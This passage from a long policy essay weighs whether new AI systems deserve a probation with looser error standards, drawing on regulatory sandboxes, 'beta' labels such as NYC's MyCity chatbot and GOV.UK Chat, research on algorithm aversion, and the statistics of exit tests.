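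In the United States, Hooper Lundy lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware among the states with their own sandboxes. Texas lets companies test AI for up to 36 months, or longer for a good reason. During the test, state officials can't punish a company for breaking a rule they have waived. They can't waive the state's core bans, though, such as the one on AI systems built to encourage people to harm themselves.

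Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. It would let developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years. That is too long to call a probation, because companies release new language models every few months, and a waiver granted for one system could cover dozens of successors that officials had not considered when they granted it.

Britain's medicines regulator runs a sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock, but it offers companies advice and testing rather than exemptions. In October 2025 the government proposed "AI Growth Labs", which would relax particular rules for supervised trials. It said the labs could not relax some protections, including those for safety, consumers and workers' rights.

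The schemes differ mainly in what the regulator gives up:

| Scheme | What the regulator gives up | What it keeps | Longest trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, Doctronic | Licensing rules and some telehealth duties | Patients' legal claims, privacy law | 3 years |
| Utah, ElizaChat | Punishment for unlicensed therapy, if the company corrects it within 30 days | Privacy standards, alerts to adults | 3 years under current law |
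| EU sandboxes | Fines, if the company acts in good faith | Liability for damage | Depends on the plan |
| EU real-world tests | The need to complete the usual checks first | Consent, reversible decisions, liability | 1 year |
| Texas | Waived rules and the penalties for breaking them | Core bans on harmful AI | 3 years, or longer for good cause |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal regulations, case by case | – | 10 years |
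| UK AI Growth Labs (proposed) | Particular rules, case by case | Safety, consumer and workers' protections | – |

These schemes let companies operate without the usual licence or approval, or forgive them when they break a rule. None sets a higher permitted error rate for new systems. Supporters of tolerating more errors at first can cite sandboxes as proof that governments will relax rules for promising technology, but not that governments have agreed to accept more harm.

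### Counting complaints

Utah had already run a sandbox for legal services. In 2020 its Supreme Court began letting non-lawyers own law firms, and letting trained non-lawyers and software give some legal advice. It did this because many people with legal problems can't afford a lawyer, which is much the same reason as for the Doctronic trial.

One strength of the court's plan was that it named the harms it was looking for. A client might get a wrong or inappropriate result, might fail to use a legal right through ignorance or bad advice, or might buy a service they didn't need. Companies had to report regularly on their work and any complaints.

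Complaints about harm have been rare, roughly one for every several thousand services. This is encouraging, but the error rate can be far higher than the complaint rate. Suppose companies provide 100,000 services and get 1% of them, or 1,000, wrong. If one in 50 of the affected clients complains, the regulator receives 20 complaints, or one for every 5,000 services.

The figure is also hard to compare with ordinary lawyers' record, because nobody counts how many services they provide per complaint. Lawyers still do or supervise much of the work in the sandbox, so a good record there is better evidence about new kinds of law firm than about software working alone.

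The court set up the sandbox as a two-year trial, then extended it to seven years, until August 2027. A longer trial produces more evidence, but it would also make the companies much harder for a court to close down, because by the seventh year they have staff, customers and investors who depend on the exemption.

### Counting investment

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial companies in 2016, and governments elsewhere have copied it. In some of its early trials, which resembled Doctronic's first stage, companies tested software that gave financial advice, and qualified advisers checked its recommendations.

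The best-known results are about how the companies did. In a 2017 review, the regulator reported that about 90% of the companies that finished testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch, and that at least 40% had attracted investment during or after their tests. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that companies raised about 15% more capital after joining than similar companies that hadn't joined yet. Their chance of raising any capital rose by about half.

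These findings are useful to a government that wants more start-ups, but they provide very little evidence about whether customers were better off. Investors might reasonably back a company because a regulator had reviewed it, or because they expected it to get its licence sooner. They could also back a company whose software gave poor pension advice, since its customers might not discover the loss for 20 years.

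The regulator required protections for customers, including a plan for closing each test down without hurting them. But only checking on customers afterwards can show whether they were harmed despite these safeguards.

Utah could do that for Doctronic, without waiting for complaints, by following its patients through hospital records and comparing them with similar patients who renewed the same drugs at a clinic. But the trial is too small to reveal a modest increase in harm. If 2% of patients normally go into hospital within three months, about 12 of 600 would do so anyway. Three extra admissions would be a 25% increase, but Utah couldn't distinguish them from chance.

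## Whether a beta label excuses errors

A company can often release an unfinished product without a regulator's permission. It can call the product a "beta" and warn users to expect mistakes. The company also sets the terms of the trial and decides when it ends. The warning may be fair to users who read it, but it does little for anyone else the mistakes affect.

### From chosen testers to everybody

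The term "beta" comes from IBM, where engineers in the 1950s ran an "A" test before announcing a product and a "B" test before manufacturing it. Software companies later used "alpha" for tests by their own staff and "beta" for tests by a limited group of outside customers. Those customers had volunteered and knew the software was unfinished. The company knew who they were and could contact them if it found a serious fault.

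The web let companies release beta software to any number of users. Google launched Gmail as an invitation-only beta in April 2004 and opened it to everyone in 2007, but kept the label until July 2009, when Gmail had tens of millions of users. By then the label was a poor guide to how reliable Gmail was. Google dropped it partly because large companies were reluctant to run their email on something that sounded like a trial.

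People who defend the practice can also cite Gmail, which offered a gigabyte of free storage when Hotmail offered two megabytes. Users could see that it was a beta and could keep their old accounts, and they got a much better service years before Google called it finished in 2009. If Gmail lost a draft, the loss fell mostly on a person who had chosen to take the risk. Making everyone wait until 2009 would have protected cautious people, but they could already protect themselves by not signing up.

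AI companies also label released products as unfinished, sometimes with a word other than "beta". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview". But people act on an AI system's answers in ways that affect others, and a wrong answer is harder to notice than a fault in an email service, such as a missing message.

### New York's chatbot for businesses

In October 2023 New York City launched a pilot of the MyCity chatbot, which answered business owners' questions about city rules. The following March, reporters from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, asked it basic questions. It replied that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances.

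Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online. He admitted its answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), but promised the city would fix the problems and end up with the best chatbot in the world. His chief adviser compared it to the early days of MapQuest, a driving-directions website that made mistakes at first but improved. NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* reports that Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the decision "reckless and irresponsible".

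The city rewrote the warning within days. An earlier note had said that the chatbot might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new text described it more prominently as a beta product and told users to double-check everything and not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that when reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes.

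MapQuest is a poor comparison because a driver who gets bad directions soon notices and loses ten minutes, whereas a café owner who wrongly takes a share of the tips may not find out for months, while the waiters lose the money. The city could also have tested the answers before anyone relied on them. A lawyer with a list of 50 common questions could probably have found these errors in an afternoon.

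The city improved some answers, but it also seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put it on a list of possible savings. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The test had lasted more than two years and ended because of a change of mayor and a budget shortfall.

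### Britain's slower release

Britain's Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built a similar chatbot but opened it to users in stages. Staff tested GOV.UK Chat in three rounds, and colleagues from across government tried to make it fail. A dozen users then tried it before the team invited a larger group.

| Stage | Who could use it | What the team found | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
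| Late 2023 | 1,000 invited people | Answers weren't accurate enough for a government site, and a few were invented | Kept it private and worked on accuracy |
| From November 2024 | 10,136 people, through selected business pages | Some reasonable questions got no answer | Taught it to ask users what they meant |
| 2025 | 641 people with a test version of the GOV.UK app | It answered 88% of the questions within its scope | Decided to offer it to all users of the app |
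| From 26 March 2026 | Anyone with the app, but without publicity | Performance matched the previous trial | Launched it officially on 14 May |

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy score rose from 76% when the team first measured it to 90% by March 2026, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The gain came partly from the team's own work and partly from better underlying models, which suppliers would have produced anyway. Each new version had to improve at least one of six qualities, such as factual accuracy or completeness, without making the others worse, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). This rule is a sensible guard against updates like the one that caused Waymo's taxis to pass school buses.

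Users' opinions would have been a much worse guide to whether the chatbot was ready for release. In the 2023 trial, nearly 70% of survey respondents found it useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the app trial, the figures were 73% and 64%, though the survey had only 45 responses, too few for small changes to be meaningful. Users already liked the chatbot when the team thought it too inaccurate to release, so the team might have launched two years earlier if it had relied on satisfaction.

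Ten per cent is still a lot of inaccurate answers. People in the app trial asked about four questions each, and if errors are independent, someone who gets four answers has a 34% chance that at least one is inaccurate. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat handled more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks before its official launch, so it may have given up to about 1,500 inaccurate answers. Many of these were probably incomplete rather than false, because the assessors mark an answer as inaccurate if it falls short of the standard for published guidance in any way.

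Some answers were wrong, though. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people on low incomes with tax, tried the chatbot in May 2026 and asked whether someone who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax. The chatbot said no tax would be due, but the tax office generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could face a large bill. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) suggests that accuracy on tax is below 90%, though from a much smaller sample.

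In August 2026 the Government Digital Service still called the chatbot "experimental". So both governments released a fallible chatbot to the public with a warning. But the British team had first measured the errors and twice decided to withhold the product from the general public. People in Britain could still read the website during the delay, so it was less convenient for them but they still had the information.

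### What a company owes after a wrong answer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page that said passengers could not apply after travelling. When Air Canada refused a refund, Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

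In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot, as though the chatbot were a separate legal person. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

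Business Law Today points out that this decision came from a tribunal rather than a court. It also leaves open whether a beta label would have made a difference, because Air Canada didn't argue that it had warned anyone. Moffatt had to prove that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. A prominent instruction to check the fare rules before buying might have made that harder, and New York's warning would presumably have given the city a better defence than Air Canada had.

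A company that escapes liability by warning users to check its chatbot's answers also gives up much of the chatbot's usefulness. If an answer saves the user five minutes and checking it takes four, the user gains one minute. If most users won't check, as the company may well know, the warning mainly shifts the losses from the chatbot's errors onto them.

### Tesla's warnings and Tesla's marketing

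Tesla labeled Autosteer, the part of its Autopilot software that keeps a car in its lane, as "beta". Elon Musk said in 2016 that the word was meant to stop drivers from becoming complacent. Tesla later sold a more ambitious system as "Full Self-Driving". That system also spent years in beta before the company renamed it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Both systems require a driver who is ready to take over.

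On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was seriously hurt.

Tesla had a reasonable argument that this was the driver's fault. The owner's manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets, and McGee admitted it, as the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla* reports. In August 2025 a jury found him mainly responsible but put 33% of the blame on Tesla, according to Claims Journal (2026). The verdict against the company was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side, thinks Tesla's marketing helped persuade jurors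 that the company deserved punishment. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* explains that the court let jurors consider the marketing together with the evidence on design and warnings.

An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides's case was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. That might matter to a jury, because a woman standing by the road, unlike the driver, has had no chance to read the manual.

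The verdict may be overturned on appeal. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, but Tesla has appealed, and business groups have filed briefs supporting it. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to justify $200 million in punitive damages. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make such systems, but Electrek reports that it died in committee in March.

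In December 2025, California's DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). From May 2021, Tesla's website had described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", but no Tesla with these features could drive itself. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV instead gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot".

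Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licences. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* (2026) notes that the company also discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Tesla has since sued to overturn the false advertising finding, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. In a separate case, a federal judge had allowed California buyers to sue together over Tesla's self-driving claims, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2026, as Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports.

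These rulings concern particular facts, and some may change on appeal. But "beta" and "supervised" are weak warnings when the product's name and advertising suggest that the car can drive itself. A regulator assessing what users have agreed to should look at the advertisements as well as the label.

### When users aren't the ones wronged

In December 2024 an iPhone feature that condenses notifications showed some users a false headline under the BBC's name. It said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. Apple's software had produced the claim while shortening several BBC alerts into one.

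The BBC complained. Apple replied that the feature was in beta and promised an update to make it clearer when a summary came from AI. After more false headlines, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

A clearer label would have helped iPhone owners, who could also have switched the feature off. It would have done much less for the BBC, which couldn't switch the feature off and whose reputation depends on people believing its headlines, and nothing for Mangione. So the bystander problem from robots and driverless cars also arises with software that can't physically touch anyone.

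### When a label can count as consent

A user can only accept a risk they roughly understand. "AI can make mistakes" is true of a system that is wrong once in ten answers and of one that is wrong once in ten thousand. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) refers to a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy", but about 10% of answers are wrong or incomplete, which isn't small. Users would learn more from a notice that gave that figure and said tax answers may be worse. In the 2023 trial, some people dismissed the warnings because they trusted the GOV.UK name, which is another reason to be specific.

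They also need a real alternative. People who dislike GOV.UK's chatbot can still use its ordinary pages. But the government hopes the chatbot will reduce calls to its helplines, which receive more than 100,000 a day. If helplines close because of the chatbot, a person who can't make sense of the written guidance will have little choice but to use it.

In October 2026 Mamdani's administration in New York City proposed a rule that would make businesses disclose when customers are dealing with an automated system and let them talk to a person instead. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. A large company could easily treat those fines as a cost of business unless the city counts each customer separately. The rule would also require systems to avoid repeatedly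 giving irrelevant or incorrect information and, at least in Sundaram's account, it makes no exception for a company that calls its chatbot a beta.

Finally, the user has to be the one who bears the loss. This is rarely entirely true, since even a lost email affects its sender, so a sensible test is whether the harm to others is minor and easy to fix. A beta program that suggests recipes would usually pass. MyCity failed this test because it advised employers about their workers' money and landlords about their tenants' homes. By 2026 its users had to accept its limitations before they could ask a question, but an employer can't accept them on a worker's behalf.

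GOV.UK Chat comes closer, because the taxpayer who gets a wrong answer is usually the one harmed. LITRG warns that the responsibility stays with the taxpayer. That seems harsh when the same government supplied the answer and collects the penalty. The government could fairly ask the person who gave away the house for the tax that was always due, but waive any penalty if they can show a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

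## Whether people forgive a machine's early errors

A probation that allows extra mistakes could fail if people give up on a new AI system after its first few errors. Even if the system improved on schedule, few people would still be using it. A warning label may protect the company from a claim, but it can't make people keep using the product. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for a reluctance to use an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it does better than a person.

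### Betting on the model

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real past students had done, using application details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made more accurate forecasts from the same details. Before the paid rounds, some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for the next ten rounds, earning a dollar for each close forecast.

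People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. People who had skipped the practice stage rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had watched it rated theirs at 2.49. Practising on their own lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a difference that could be due to chance.

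People's high opinion of their own ability can't fully explain this. In a later study, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first study, and watching the model still made them less likely to choose it. However, they were more willing to bet on the model than the first group had been when the alternative was betting on themselves.

The effect also varied a lot in size. On a scale from 0 (seeing the model perform alongside a person made no difference to people's choices) to 1 (it decided every choice), the published statistics work out at about 0.38 for the first study and 0.23 for the one with strangers. The figures are only 0.12 and 0.15 for two online studies, in which 410 and 1,036 people predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. The human forecasters in those two studies made nearly twice as much error as the model. A big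 advantage for the model may therefore weaken the aversion without removing it, although the participants and the task were also different.

### Seeing a system improve

Participants in these studies watched a model that made mistakes and never improved. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested what happens when the model does improve. They asked 452 people to imagine managing a call centre and estimate how many calls would come in on a given day. An adviser, either an "industry expert" or "prediction software", gave its estimate too. Most participants saw the adviser's estimates and the true numbers over eight practice rounds, and a ninth round determined their bonus.

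The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 4,000 calls, hears 5,000 from the adviser and settles on 4,400 has given the advice a weight of 40%. The average weights were:

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Human expert | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Eight rounds without improvement | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Eight rounds with steady improvement | 54.9% | 63.6% |

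Software that visibly improved kept most of its influence on people, while software that kept making errors of about the same size lost much of its influence. The improving software had the worse overall record, with an average error of 6.3% over the eight rounds compared with 5.5% for the other. It started with an error of 12%, but the two were about equally accurate by the end. This is the best experimental support for early tolerance, because people gave more weight to a system that started badly and got better than to one that had been fairly good all along. But the participants saw the whole improvement in one sitting, whereas a patient who gets a wrong answer may have to wait months for the next version.

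A weight of 39.9% may not have been too low. In a trial run of a similar task, people were off by 5.5% on average, the same as the software that didn't improve. If two forecasters are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, each should get a weight of 50%. By that standard, people who had never seen the software err trusted it far too much, and those who had seen it err were closer to the right weight. A regulator might want the users of a system on probation to become this wary.

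### Hearing that a system improves

In other experiments, people heard about the improvement but didn't see it happen. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven preregistered studies and concludes that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Walsh's *Building Trust with the Algorithms in Our Lives* describes one of the studies, in which participants chose between a psychologist and an algorithm to assess somebody's personality. With no further information, 75% chose the psychologist. When another group read that each had been right 60% of the time in the first three months, 70% by six months and 80% over the year, 66% chose the algorithm.

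The share choosing the algorithm rose from 25% to 66%, a large change for a few lines of text. Some of the increase may not be due to learning, though, because the second group also found out that the algorithm was as accurate as the psychologist, which the first group could not have known.

*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people used an algorithm more when it was labeled with the single word "learning". Its five studies had 1,167 participants, who made financial or health decisions with money at stake. The label had a larger effect once the accuracy of the algorithm's advice had passed a certain threshold.

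Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, compared messages a company might give users after its AI goes through a period of frequent errors. They had 300 people identify shapes or animals with help from a simulated AI that was accurate at first, then unreliable, then accurate again. Before the last phase, the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better, announced that its model had been updated, or gave no message. Better accuracy alone restored only part of the lost trust. An apology worked better than a promise, and a denial worked worst of all. Announcing an update raised trust above its original level, even though the AI was no more accurate than the one that apologised.

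Companies could easily abuse people's patience with systems labeled as "learning". Most deployed models don't change between releases, so companies using that label would usually be asking for patience with a system that isn't improving. A real update can also make a system worse, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed. A regulator could require a company to show that its system's error rate has fallen on a similar mix of cases before advertising that the system learns.

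### Insulin, floods and diagrams

Outside the laboratory, people may be more forgiving. In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin analysed 221,000 decisions about insulin doses. Patients cut their use of a dosing algorithm after it made a mistake, but by less than they increased it after making a mistake themselves, which is the opposite of what the admissions experiment would suggest. The finding deserves a lot of weight because these were real patients making decisions that affected their health. However, people who distrusted the algorithm from the start may never have used it enough to affect the figures.

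*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) reports a study in which 87 people played ten rounds of a game about flood defences. In each round, the players forecast a river's level, received advice from an "algorithm" or an "expert", and decided how high to stack the sandbags. The first piece of advice was terrible, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, but the rest was good. The bad advice didn't turn people away from the algorithm more than from the expert. Between the second round and the last, the weight they gave to advice rose by 28 percentage points more for the algorithm than for the expert, or by 32 points after allowing for their initial expectations.

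With so few players, those numbers are very rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 32 points runs from about 2 to 62. A difference of 25 points in how people reacted right after the bad advice could also have gone undetected.

The most recent of these experiments used generative AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each diagram it got right.

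The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool kept failing at the same rates, a try would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Going from one failure to five therefore lowered the value of a try by 20 cents but the average bid by only 6. Some participants may have doubted their own ability to write instructions for the tool, which would have kept all the bids low. Still, participants didn't abandon a tool that had just failed half the time. The researchers had expected mistakes on easy diagrams to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but found no clear difference in the bids.

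### Why the results differ

Participants in the admissions experiment had to choose either the model or themselves for all ten rounds, whereas a patient who rejects one dose from an algorithm can accept the next. Lin tested in a laboratory whether this difference could explain people's reactions, and found that they were harder on algorithms in one-off decisions and harder on themselves in repeated ones.

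That matters for choosing where to run a probation. People who use a service every few weeks, such as for prescription renewals, may regain trust in it after an error if it handles their later requests well. Someone who asks a government chatbot about tax on a house they're giving to their sister will probably never ask again, so later answers won't have a chance to restore their trust.

The flood players also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods on their screens, so they could tell that the first piece of advice was unusually bad. Users of a new product have no such record, but the company could provide one by publishing results from a silent trial.

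People also differ in what they compare a machine with. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), an MIT summary of two experiments, reports that the aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human forecaster's became larger. People turned against an AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, rather than when it did worse than they had expected of it.

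If that is right, people who overrate human experts will abandon machines that are already more accurate. Suppose patients believe doctors get 1% of prescription renewals wrong, when the true figure is 5%. An AI that gets 3% wrong would look three times as bad as a doctor, although it makes fewer mistakes. A regulator could help by publishing the human error rate next to the AI's, but for many tasks nobody has measured the human rate.

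Self-driving cars face the same difficulty. A car that is 10% safer than the average driver, like the early ones in RAND's model, will look dangerous to people who believe, some of them correctly, that they drive much better than average.

Describing a new system as a novice won't make people much more forgiving of its mistakes if they judge those mistakes against what a human would have done. The description could still make a mistake less surprising. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research that found people's reliance on an algorithm depends on whether they hear it described as a novice or an expert.

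### Bad first impressions

A relaxed standard would put the most errors at the start, when they may damage trust most. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which a serious error soon after people started using an algorithm substantially and persistently reduced their reliance on it. A similar error after long use had a smaller effect that soon wore off.

*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) also found that early errors do more damage than late ones, but the damage didn't last as long. In the experiment, 208 people assessed 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. They said they trusted the AI less after an early or late error, but they followed its advice less only after an early one, and they returned to it later in the experiment. Experiments with robots have produced conflicting results. In one, a failure at the end of a task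 lowered trust more than an earlier failure, while in another, severe errors did more harm at the start.

"Early" in these experiments means early in one person's use of the system, not early in the system's life. Someone who signs up for a three-year-old service today and gets a wrong answer has also had an early error. If a system has a 5% error rate, about 23% of new users will get at least one error in their first five tries. At a 1% error rate, about 5% will. A small trial therefore limits the damage to trust as well as the direct harm, because most people will form their first impression from a later, better version.

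Giving people some control also helps. In *When Algorithms Err*, the timing of an error mattered little when users had more say in how to use the predictions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. But people who are less accurate than the AI may make its results worse by changing them, as Emanuel and colleagues argue about doctors.

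### When one failure damages the rest

A small trial can't protect a system's reputation from other systems' failures. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, on mistakes by AI in government services. People generalized more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one official's failure to other officials. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as a more uniform group than humans.

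People are sometimes right to generalise from one machine's error to other machines. If one Waymo taxi drives past a stopped school bus, the others running the same software will probably do it too. People have much weaker grounds for generalising when one city's benefits system fails and they lose faith in another city's parking system, which a different company built for a different purpose.

This spread of distrust gives regulators a reason to be stricter with early errors than a company would choose to be. A company that releases a poor system gets all the revenue from an early launch, but its competitors and other public services share the loss of trust. The makers of a careful product may be unable to protect themselves, since people who have already decided that AI doesn't work won't hear about their good record. Kalra's fear that one crash could cause a backlash against all driverless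 cars is an extreme version of this.

### Keeping the users and losing the argument

People can keep using a system while blaming the company that runs it and opposing the policy that let it operate. The experiments on choosing, bidding and taking advice measure only use, which is an ambiguous sign of forgiveness outside the laboratory. If a government closes its telephone helpline, people may turn to its chatbot for lack of an alternative, without having forgiven its errors.

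Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) found in *When Algorithms Fail* that consumers are less forgiving of a brand after an algorithm's failure if the algorithm has human characteristics, uses machine learning, or does a subjective or interactive task. A chatty AI health adviser could have all of these traits. Telling customers that it learns may attract more of them, but may also make them angrier with the company when it hurts someone.

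People also tend to judge an algorithm's error more harshly than an identical human one. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, studied 1,199 people to see how much this is because humans are the conventional choice. If convention plays a part, the harshness may fade as AI becomes the normal way of doing a job. A probationary label could delay that by marking the system as an exception.

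People's choice to use a machine doesn't show whether they would accept a higher permitted error rate. A woman who takes a driverless taxi to work every day might still object to a law that lets a new company's taxis crash more often, particularly if her children walk to school, while someone who would never ride in one might support a well-run trial. To find out, a government has to ask people about the policy itself and state the expected number of extra errors, rather than ask a general question such as "Do you support innovation in transport?"

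### What forgiveness can't settle

Even if almost everyone forgave a new AI system's early mistakes and kept using it, that wouldn't make the mistakes acceptable. The people who forgive are often not the people who were hurt. A passenger who took a Cruise taxi the week after one dragged a pedestrian along the street could overlook the crash for their own purposes, but couldn't forgive it on the pedestrian's behalf. People also can't forgive an error they never discover. And if announcing a model update can raise trust without any gain in accuracy, trust partly measures how well a company communicates.

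The reply is that lost trust harms people too. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that after people followed an AI's prediction and would have done better without it, they trusted the AI less on the next task and their own predictions got worse. The analysis was exploratory, but the logic is simple, since people who stop listening to a good adviser make more mistakes.

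People who stop using a machine after it errs could end up with many more wrong answers. Suppose a tax office's staff get 6% of answers wrong and its chatbot gets 3% wrong. If a widely reported blunder sends 20,000 people a month back to the staff, they will receive 1,200 wrong answers a month instead of 600. Nobody will blame the chatbot for the extra 600, and newspapers probably won't report them.

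But this result holds only because the chatbot was already better than the staff, in which case it didn't need a relaxed standard. If it got 8% of answers wrong, the same 20,000 people would avoid 400 wrong answers a month by leaving. Their distrust would harm them only if the chatbot later became better than the staff and they still refused to use it. Anyone who wants to release a system while it is still worse than people therefore has to count this later harm as an effect of the early errors, along with the harm the errors do directly.

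## How a probation should end

A probation has to end in a decision, and if nobody has agreed on the criteria in advance, the easiest decision is to extend it. Google kept the beta label on Gmail for five years, and no outsider could make it remove the label. A regulator is under more pressure to extend than Google was, because after a year patients rely on the system and the company can always argue that it needs more data. The exemption then becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

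An exit test defines the evidence a system must produce to leave a probationary stage, or the failure that sends it back or ends the trial. Before writing one, a regulator has to know how much a given record can prove, which is usually less than people expect.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI has handled n cases without a dangerous error. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

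(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who might conclude that they would never have a disaster with a particular operation because they had not yet had one.

By this rule, 250 clean cases, the number Utah requires for each group of medicines, show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a system that makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases has a 78% chance of making none in 250. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases.

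The 95% means that a system at or above the limit will pass the test no more than 5% of the time. A system that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe.

A test that allows no errors also fails many good systems. A regulator can allow a few errors, but then needs more cases to be equally sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000:

| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 passes |
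|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 12 | 19,450 | 82% |

The system in the last column is twice as safe as the limit requires, but the shortest test would reject it nearly four times out of five. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of test cases before testing starts, using the failure limit and the acceptable risks of passing a bad system and failing a good one.

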